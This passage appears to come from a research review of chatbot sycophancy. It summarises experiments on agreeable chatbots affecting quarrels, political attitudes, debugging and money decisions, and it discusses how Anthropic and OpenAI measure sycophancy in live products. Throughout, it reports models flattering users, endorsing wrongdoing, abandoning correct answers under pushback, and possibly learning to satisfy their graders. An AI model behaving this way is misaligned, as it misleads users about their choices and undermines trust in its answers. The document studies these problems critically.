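A company may still have a reason to slant its chatbot's answers even if users are better informed. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the topics it advertises. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is to move some answers towards what users already believe, even though users know the policy.

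### The assumption that separates the two sides

The two sides make different assumptions about how users think the chatbot chose its reply. Chandra's naive user and the user in Batista and Griffiths's analysis treat the reply as a fair sample of the evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann's user expects a slant and is right about its average size. The suspicious user is in between, because she knows what kind of slant to expect but has to learn its size.

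Real people probably differ in this respect. PPC Land notes that some users who detect flattery become more sceptical, while others accept it as valid or even welcome it. The receivers studied by Farina and colleagues discounted selected evidence, but by too little. In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning people about slanted suggestions did not reduce their effect, so telling users about a slant may not be enough for them to correct for it.

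Conlon and Schwardmann found in their experiment that a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. This doesn't establish that users allowed for the chatbot's slant, because the fourth row of the table shows that users who expect no slant can also move closer together. For example, advice of $600 pulls someone down from $700 even if she takes it at face value. In this model, such users move apart only when the slant is more than half of the original gap.

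A better test would change what people expect while keeping the reply the same. Researchers could randomly assign people to a series of conversations with either a very sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one, revealing the correct answer after each conversation. Everyone would then receive an identical reply to a new question. If users learn to discount, those used to flattery should give less weight to a reply that agrees with them. An investor who leans towards $700 and expects a $100 slant would treat neutral advice of $500 as if it were $400 and settle on $550, while one who expects no slant would settle on $600. If people take replies at face value, the two groups should respond alike.

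The closest existing evidence is mixed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, advice brought frequent AI users closer together than it brought infrequent users, as discounting predicts. But its effect did not reliably differ between the first five tasks and the last five. Frequent users may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to sycophancy, and five short tasks may be too few to learn a chatbot's habits.

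## What experiments show about agreeable chatbots and people's decisions

Experiments on how agreeable chatbots affect people seem to have conflicting results. In one set of experiments, people whose chatbot agreed with them became more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to apologise. In another experiment, a chatbot that favoured each person's leaning still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the teams compared their chatbots with different things.

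### How often models endorse what users do

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by comparing 11 models with people. They used 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 Reddit posts, as did the ELEPHANT benchmark, which Myra Cheng also led, but here they measured whether a response endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

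According to the abstract, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure is a difference in percentage points, though Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as a ratio. The paper's 2025 preprint, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues under the same title, gives the counts for requests for advice. Of the human responses that took a clear position, 39% endorsed the user's action. For the models, the share ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as high. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at 58%. The published article gives the difference for these requests as 48 in its main text and 49 in its abstract.

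These shares leave out the roughly 70% of responses that took no clear position. The table, calculated from the same counts, includes them.

| Responses to requests for advice | Endorsed the action | Objected to it | No clear position |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

Models still endorsed the user's action about twice as often as people did, but the gap shrank to 13 percentage points. The difference in criticism was larger, with people objecting in about one response in five and models in about one in thirty.

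The researchers set the unclear responses aside because their two annotators agreed on only 49% of labels when they had to distinguish implicit approval from neutrality, but on 84% when they only had to separate clear approval from clear disapproval.

On the Reddit posts, models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero because the study used only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as a student's idea of pasting a supervisor's signature onto some work. Models endorsed the act in 47% of their clear responses, but this set had no human comparison.

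Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baseline in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, which had published the article. Meng accepted that the experiments show cause and effect. But Meng argued that top-rated comments and expert replies may not reflect how people normally talk to each other, since humans flatter one another too (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). Meng also warned that less sycophantic models might seem less empathetic.

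In their reply, also called *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They defended the comparison with uninvolved strangers by arguing that many people expect a chatbot to be neutral, and they had found similar results with paid online judges. It is still unknown whether a friend's answers would be closer to a model's. The hospital worker's friends might well congratulate her on the job offer, but she would know that their friendship could influence their response.

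### Experiments on quarrels

The researchers then tested how such agreement affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from Reddit. In one dilemma, a man tells his parents at a Christmas gathering that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife has had a miscarriage, and the news gets out. Reddit readers had judged the person in each dilemma to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. Each participant read either an agreeable reply based on GPT-4o's or one that sided with the Reddit readers.

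In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot had a system prompt with instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", while the other had instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both had instructions to be polite and empathetic.

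Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making things better or changing their own behaviour. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who received agreement and people who received criticism.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
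| Imagined conflict, with a reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The margins of error in the live-chat experiment imply effect sizes of about *d* = 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.3 for willingness to repair. The effects may be smaller in live chats because people are harder to sway about their own lives, but the conflicts also differed, since the researchers had asked for ones in which reasonable people could take either side.

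Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Writing a message is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody sent the messages.

People rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they were about 13% more willing to use the same chatbot again. A warm tone didn't change how they judged the conflict. They trusted the source more when told it was a human rather than an AI, but this didn't change how much the reply influenced their judgements.

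Few users seem to have recognised that the agreeable chatbot was being sycophantic. In written comments, 7% of those who used it called it objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who used the critical one. Stanford (2026) suggests that this is because models rarely tell users they are "right" and tend to use neutral, academic language. When one user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, the model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

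In the live chats, the average rating for feeling in the right was about 4.2 with the critical chatbot and 5.2 with the agreeable one. None of the three experiments included people who received no advice, so it is unclear how much of this difference came from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves and how much from the agreeable one making them surer they were right.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, explaining that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. They also gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without the special instructions. Both models endorsed users' actions nearly as often as the agreeable chatbot did, so the agreeable chatbot resembled a real product and the critical one did not. The experiments establish that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see a quarrel, but not that consulting an ordinary chatbot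 makes people less willing to apologise than consulting nobody.

### One-sided facts and flattery

An agreeable reply usually contains both arguments and praise, and either could change someone's mind. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) separated the two in three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their beliefs had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

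One-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation made them enjoy the conversation more. A company that removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts might therefore make its chatbot less pleasant without making it less polarising. Users would be unlikely to notice that the facts were one-sided, since participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

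These chatbots were more extreme than ordinary products. The effects came from models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann note in their account of the work that standard models had no effect on participants' political attitudes.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants received information that either favoured or opposed the system, and each version had either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own.

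The researchers assigned the slant at random, regardless of what participants already believed, so it corresponds to a default tilt (*b* in the earlier formula) rather than the tendency to follow the user's view (*s*). This makes the experiment a useful comparison between the two, although slanted information can sway people more easily on ranked-choice voting because many know little about it. Participants who had encountered the system before were less susceptible to both the slant and the tone.

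People who trusted AI beforehand were less susceptible to the slant, but people who believed that machines are more objective or accurate than humans (the "machine heuristic") were more susceptible. A general measure of trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to who needs protection.

### Novices who start with the wrong idea

Unlike opinions about a voting system, changes to a computer program can be tested to see whether they make it work better. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to improve two faulty programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wines. Each program contained four planted mistakes. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program, and used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic one for the other.

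Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions read each message and flagged the student's mistaken beliefs for the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with those beliefs, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected them.

The researchers scored each repaired program on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant matching a version with every mistake fixed. Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot but only 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not reliably better than leaving the program alone. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 41 and 63 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

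The students expressed misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar extent, but the quality of the advice differed. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a question based on a misconception, received code for an irrelevant fix and spent several rounds trying to get the code to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said later.

Sycophancy seems mainly to have left students' mistakes in place. Before and after each task, students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program. The less sycophantic chatbot shifted their mistaken beliefs towards the truth, but the sycophantic one did not reliably do so. Neither chatbot significantly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already correct.

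When asked to compare the chatbots, 17 of the 24 students mentioned nothing related to sycophancy. Twelve had noticed no difference, and five mentioned something else, such as the formatting. Some had noticed poorer results but blamed their own questions. On average, the students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

The effect in this experiment is probably larger than it would be with an ordinary chatbot. The less sycophantic version had unusually good information because another model had identified the students' mistakes. The researchers also had students write down their theories before chatting, because in trial runs the two chatbots had behaved alike when someone just asked what was wrong with the code. The result applies to novices who present a wrong diagnosis to a chatbot that could have corrected it. It doesn't show whether the sycophantic chatbot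 was worse than no help, because no students worked alone.

### When opposite leanings move closer

Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without a chatbot. In March 2026, about 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30. The researchers had adapted the set from an earlier project so that they could not pick tasks to suit a particular result. The tasks included choosing how much of $3 to share with a stranger, dividing an investment, estimating someone's tax bill and deciding whether to support a policy that raised both incomes and prices. Most decisions affected how much money participants received.

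For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, a baseline chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or a more sycophantic one instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning. Everyone went through all three conditions, on different tasks. A typical conversation lasted three minutes and began with an editable, ready-made message stating the participant's leaning.

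The researchers compared the average choices of two groups of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, the gap between the groups should grow.

| | No chatbot | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

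The baseline chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with both groups moving by similar amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about the same as it was without a chatbot, and the difference between the two chatbots was highly significant. Sycophancy pushed people apart, but not enough to outweigh whatever else in the conversations was bringing them together.

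The baseline chatbot brought people closer in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the effect was at least marginally significant in ten of them. There was comparably strong evidence that it pushed people apart in only one task, in which they said how much they would pay for coffee. The effect did not differ reliably between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

The most likely explanation is that users learned something. Even in the baseline chatbot's slanted conversations, 38% of the arguments supported the other side, and users may not have thought of them before. People moved closer together when the chatbot mentioned more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments. The time they spent chatting made no detectable difference, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation. These patterns are correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign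 the number of facts.

The results also agree with those of Rathje and colleagues about what matters in a reply. The share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than the chatbot's open agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Flattery didn't seem to make users more receptive to opposing arguments.

Two groups can move closer together without making better decisions. In tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, a small improvement. Most of the tasks had no correct answer, and in those, a default tilt that steers everyone towards the same view could also make the groups converge. Participants also became more confident in their decisions, but the number puzzle by Batista and Griffiths showed that confidence can rise without accuracy.

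### What experts predicted

Most specialists did not expect this result. Before publishing it, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make people's choices diverge. Only 10% predicted that the choices would converge at least as much as they did.

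Senior researchers predicted the results no better than junior ones, and economists no better than computer scientists. Most of the experts who did predict convergence expected sycophancy to backfire, for example because users would find the flattery suspicious. The more sycophantic chatbot produced less convergence, so that explanation is wrong for this experiment. Only 2.4% of the experts predicted both that the baseline chatbot would produce convergence and that extra sycophancy would reduce it.

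The survey may have made the experts look more mistaken than they were. Respondents were given a definition of sycophancy and asked about it before they made their forecasts, which could have led them to focus on flattery and forget that a chatbot also provides information. But many discussions of chatbots also start with sycophancy, so the survey may have captured how experts usually approach the question.

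### Whether companies have a reason to add more flattery

If users want more sycophancy than the baseline chatbot provided, companies may supply it, and the convergence could disappear. To see how typical their chatbot was, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 opening messages, one for each leaning on each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. They included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the study's more sycophantic chatbot.

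The researchers found no significant trend since 2024. This is reassuring for opening replies to practical questions, but it doesn't cover later replies, where most of the sycophancy failures in the FIGS test occurred. The method also makes differences between models harder to see, because the researchers scored replies as evenly balanced when they contained no identifiable arguments for either side, which happened in about a quarter of cases.

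After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable the chatbot was from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like the same one again. The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. About 65% of participants wanted to keep their chatbot, and extra sycophancy lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, a marginally significant drop. The choice of model had a larger effect, with participants 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to keep GPT-5.2 than GPT-4o.

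This seems to contradict the preference for agreement that Cheng and colleagues found, but the two teams offered people different choices. Being told that your conduct was reasonable is more pleasant than being told that it was morally unacceptable, but people who already receive plenty of agreement don't necessarily want more. Both results would make sense if users liked some agreement but tired of too much.

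OpenAI's overly sycophantic update of April 2025 is a reason for caution, because the users who tested it seemed to like it. But the update also changed several other things, so they may have liked those changes rather than the flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people turn to chatbots mainly for the decisions in which agreement does the most damage. Participants were keenest to consult the chatbot on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less keen on moral ones. The convergence was, if anything, larger in the tasks for which they wanted a chatbot. However, the tasks included nothing as personal as relationships, which many people ask chatbots about.

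### Why the results differ

The experiments answer different questions, mainly because they use different comparison groups.

| Work | Comparison for the agreeable chatbot | Main outcome | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Chatbot that called the user wrong | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair | Personal quarrels |
| Rathje and colleagues | Chatbot that challenged the user | Extremity and certainty of attitudes | Political issues |
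| Bo and colleagues | Chatbot that corrected the user's mistakes | Quality of the repaired program | Debugging |
| *AI-Supported Information Seeking* | Neutral tone | Attitude to a policy | Ranked-choice voting |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot, or a more sycophantic one | Choices, often for money | 30 short decisions |

Conlon and Schwardmann's results appear to conflict with the other experiments only because their experiment included a group without a chatbot. Their more sycophantic chatbot left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than their less sycophantic one. All the teams that compared two chatbots found that the more agreeable one favoured the user's existing position or left more mistakes uncorrected. This is good evidence that developers can reduce the influence by making a model less sycophantic.

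Testing whether people would be better off without a chatbot requires a group that doesn't use one. A hospital manager deciding whether to let staff use a chatbot needs that comparison, while an engineer choosing between two versions needs a comparison of those versions. Conlon and Schwardmann's design includes both comparisons, but only for the kinds of decisions they tested.

The subject probably matters too. A chatbot can improve a tax estimate by explaining how tax brackets work. In a quarrel, it has only one person's account of what happened, so the main thing it can add is often how the other person may have felt. The agreeable chatbot in the live-chat experiment mentioned this in fewer than 10% of its messages. If convergence depends on learning something new, a chatbot that leaves out the other person's perspective can contribute little to it.

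Conlon and Schwardmann's moral tasks don't settle this. Sharing $3 with a stranger involves fairness, but it doesn't require anyone to admit that they hurt a friend. The researchers accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions closely tied to a person's identity. The hospital worker's job offer lies somewhere in between. A chatbot can tell her facts she doesn't know about stock options and pensions, but its only information about her manager comes from her complaints.

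The experiments also measured different outcomes. Many of the choices in the other experiment cost participants money, which makes them better evidence about decisions than people's free ratings of their own conduct, though the sums were small. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do and did not check whether anyone later apologised. Intentions formed just after a conversation may fade or change when the other person reacts.

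None of the experiments followed people for weeks. The longest involved about an hour to an hour and a half of tasks, and most conversations lasted minutes. Over longer periods, repeated flattery could strengthen a mistaken belief or teach users to discount what the chatbot tells them.

Experience with chatbots may protect people. In Bo and colleagues' study, sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of students who regularly used chatbots, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding of stronger convergence among frequent AI users. But neither team assigned regular chatbot use at random, so experience may not be the cause.

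The best way to connect the two sets of results would be to add two groups to the live-chat experiment. One would write about their conflict without receiving a reply, and the other would discuss it with an unmodified chatbot. If the people who used the chatbot ended up less willing to apologise than those who only wrote, ordinary chatbots would be making people more stubborn. If both groups were equally willing, the difference Cheng and colleagues found would be due more to the critical chatbot than to the agreeable one.

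## How influence is measured in products already in use

In most of the experiments described so far, recruited participants used a chatbot or web page that researchers had set up, often for only a few minutes. These experiments show that agreement or a slanted summary can change people's minds, but not how often commercial products give either to people asking their own questions. To study products in use, companies and outside researchers classify real conversations, compare two versions in an A/B test, or hide a feature from randomly chosen users.

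### Classifying real conversations

The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations with its Claude chatbot from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier, here a language model with written instructions for sorting text, then picked out roughly 38,000 conversations (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, rather than for facts or general opinions. The hospital worker's question about her job offer would have counted. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

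Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Far more people asked about relationships than about spirituality, so relationships produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, about a third of the total if the percentages are right. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when they asked it to.

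Anthropic attributes part of the problem to pushback. Users objected to what Claude said in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. (These two rates imply an overall average of about 10%, so the published figures don't quite fit together.)

The extra pushback can't explain much of the gap by itself. At those rates, six more conversations with pushback per hundred would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point, while the rate in relationship conversations was 16 points above average. Either pushback has a much larger effect in relationship conversations than elsewhere, or something else is responsible, such as the one-sided accounts. The criteria also make some link between pushback and sycophancy inevitable, because a model can fail to keep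 its position under challenge only if someone challenges it.

### Classifier error and self-grading

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags some honest ones, so

measured rate = true rate × share caught + (1 − true rate) × share wrongly flagged

A measured sycophancy rate of 9% is compatible with quite different true rates, depending on the classifier's errors. In a hypothetical example, a classifier that catches 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag about 9% of all conversations when the true rate is 5%. One that catches 60% and wrongly flags 1% will also flag about 9% when the true rate is nearly 14%.

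Anthropic's staff refined the grader's instructions and checked a small subset of its results by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. Anthropic says in the appendix to an earlier study of about 4.5 million conversations that it adjusted its definitions and prompts until Claude and human labellers agreed more than 80% of the time. Such agreement is weak evidence that a classifier works when the behaviour is uncommon. If 9% of conversations are sycophantic, a classifier that never flags anything is right 91% of the time.

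Comparisons between topics are more reliable than the rates themselves if the classifier makes similar mistakes on each topic. Its mistakes may differ for spirituality, where there is often no agreed standard for judging whether praise or agreement is deserved. For example, it could misclassify respect for someone's faith as flattery.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, and a Claude model graded other Claude models. If training has given them the same standard for frankness, the grader will miss the faults they share. It also can't easily detect a one-sided selection of facts because, like the user, it sees only one conversation and not what Claude tells people who lean the other way. Anthropic published an unflattering figure of 38%, which suggests it wasn't just looking for good news, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the conversations are private.

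Transcripts also provide little evidence of influence. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from them whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead. In 22% of cases, people mentioned other sources of support, such as friends, family or professionals. The company proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance. Something of that kind is needed to learn what happened to them, because the 9% figure measures only how Claude behaved.

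### Retraining Claude on relationship advice

Anthropic used the results to change its next models. Staff identified how people pushed back before Claude gave in, such as by criticising its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to create artificial conversations about relationships. During training, the model wrote two responses to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the responses followed Anthropic's published principles for its models.

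To test the new models, Anthropic used real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. It gave the new model part of such a conversation as though the new model had written the earlier replies. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said, so this makes it harder for the new model to change course. The test is deliberately difficult, so the resulting rates don't estimate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

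Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice, and it also improved on other topics. In one conversation, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer when the person pushed back. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but noted that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

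It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the new training material. Many things change between one model and the next, and Anthropic says it can't make a causal claim without a version of the model that skipped the material. The results are also uncertain because Claude was the grader in both training and testing, and a model can learn to produce whatever its grader scores highly. Opus 4.7 improved on other topics too, so it is less likely to have simply memorised the right responses to a few patterns of argument about relationships.

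### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports early A/B tests that measured sycophancy in live use. In a random sample of responses, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5's main model than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell by 64% (from 0.145 to 0.052), so the two methods roughly agree.

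The live figures show only relative changes. A fall of 69% could mean a change from 10% of responses to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%, and the difference would matter to users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the same kind of grader measured the result, some of the improvement may only reflect the model learning to avoid what that grader detects.

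Rare behaviour is even harder to count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships or obligations. A model that flatters people could encourage this reliance, though it is distinct from sycophancy. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of emotional reliance. If three messages in 10,000 show such signs, a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms for every three real cases. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

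OpenAI reports that the same update reduced unsatisfactory replies about emotional reliance by about 80% in live use. In its automated grading of difficult test conversations, the failure rate was 3%, down from 50% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The figures differ partly because the comparison models differ and partly because people disagree about what a good reply is. Across the mental health topics in the study, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

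OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method the company began using that year to forecast how often a new model will show particular behaviors. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, deletes the last reply, has the new model write a replacement and grades the result. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The method can't measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Because it replaces only one reply, it also can't show how the new model's answers would change the course of a conversation.

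OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the method to predict, for instance, that unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) list 19 categories for these simulations in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, including emotional reliance but not sycophancy.

System cards also contain many results that are easy to mistake for rates in normal use. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI draws its safety tests for users under 18 partly from difficult real cases, and warns against treating the scores as estimates of how often the behaviour normally occurs. Results from difficult cases can also differ from live results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a statistically insignificant decline on a simulated test of emotional reliance, but no increase in undesirable responses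 during live experiments. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparities.

### What an A/B test leaves out

An A/B test assigns versions at random, so it can show that a change to the product caused a change in what users did. But companies usually record measures such as ratings, time spent and whether people return. A version can do well on these and still be too agreeable, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did.

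Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose a new version is warmer, which adds 0.10 points to the average rating of every reply on a five-point scale. It also makes five more replies in every hundred misleading. Users who notice that a reply is misleading rate it two points lower, but only one in five notices. The average rating then changes by

0.10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 2 = +0.08

The new version does better in the test. Even if every user noticed every misleading reply, the loss would be 0.10 points and the two versions would tie.

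Users often can't notice, because they rate a reply before they know how things turned out. The hospital worker would learn only years later whether her stock options were worth anything. The students in Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment rated two chatbots as equally helpful, although one had left their programs barely better than before. Retention has the same problem, because someone who leaves annoyed by an accurate answer counts against the more honest version, even if the answer saved her money. Misled users might also lose trust and leave over the course of a year, but a test that lasts a few weeks would end before then.

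A company could measure more, as OpenAI did when it counted sycophantic replies in GPT-5's live tests, but that count doesn't measure the replies' effect on readers. To measure that effect, the company would have to ask a sample of users, before and after a conversation, what they believe about questions with known answers and how confident they are. It would need to measure confidence separately because confidence can rise when accuracy doesn't, as happened in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle. For a decision with no correct answer, the company could check whether the user can give the main reason against it, then ask some months later whether they regret it.

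Many users will ignore surveys, those who answer may be unusual, and being asked about a topic such as pensions might prompt someone to think about it. The company can reduce the last problem by giving some users only the follow-up survey.

Researchers can also follow users over longer periods. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused the harm, because people chose how much to use it and those who were already lonely may have used it more.

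### Hiding Google's summaries from some users

Outsiders usually can't run an A/B test on a company's product. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) instead used a Chrome extension that changed Google's results page on the user's own computer. They recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and followed each for up to two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of the people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so few could have changed their behaviour because they knew what was being tested.

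Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overview the extension had hidden. The overviews cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 72%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen report a 39.8% fall in clicks and say that people who did click spent about as long on the websites in both groups.

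Only overviews at the top of the page had a detectable effect on clicks. But in Xu and colleagues' experiment with mock search pages, a summary in the middle of the page still changed attitudes. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since people can read a summary and still click on a result. Google also decides where its overviews appear, so the searches with lower ones may have been of a different kind.

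Agarwal and Sen measured people's behaviour and satisfaction, but not their beliefs about what they searched for. In the final survey, the two groups did not differ noticeably in their ratings of how easy information was to find, how good it was, or how much they trusted AI-generated information in general. The experiment therefore can't show whether people without overviews ended up better, worse or equally well informed. It does show that a satisfaction survey can miss a large change in behaviour, because overviews cut visits to outside websites by more than a third without noticeably changing satisfaction.

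The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. Those who stayed were less satisfied and clicked on fewer websites. But so many others removed the extension or bypassed it that Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

### How many people a test needs

Adding questions about beliefs to such an experiment would be cheap. Finding enough people would be harder. If each group contains *n* people, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*), measured in standard deviations. A result counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true effect *d* has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for *n* gives

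*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*²

A study needs about 800 people per group to detect an effect of *d* = 0.14, the difference that Shu and colleagues found between GPT-4o's default history summaries and Wikipedia's. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting an effect of 0.05 takes 6,400 per group.

The browser-extension experiment had about 385 people in each of its two main groups, enough to detect an effect of about 0.2. If it had measured beliefs and found no effect, the true effect could easily have been as large as 0.14. Small experiments also tend to overstate the effects they find, because when a test is unlikely to detect the true effect, the results that reach significance tend to be those inflated by chance.

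In real use, people who never ask the relevant question also lower the average effect. If a framing shifts opinion by 0.14 among people who read the answer, but only one user in ten asks the question, the average effect across all users is 0.014, and detecting it takes about 82,000 people per group. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only people who asked the question, as Agarwal and Sen did with searches that triggered an overview, but they then have to recruit far more people than they can use.

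A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily get samples this large. With 5 million people in each group, it could detect an effect of 0.002 in anything its software records automatically. If it had to survey them about their beliefs and one in a hundred replied, it would still have 50,000 answers per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.018. The companies whose products may be influencing users' beliefs are therefore also the best able to measure small effects on those beliefs.

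### Why a small effect can't be multiplied by a billion

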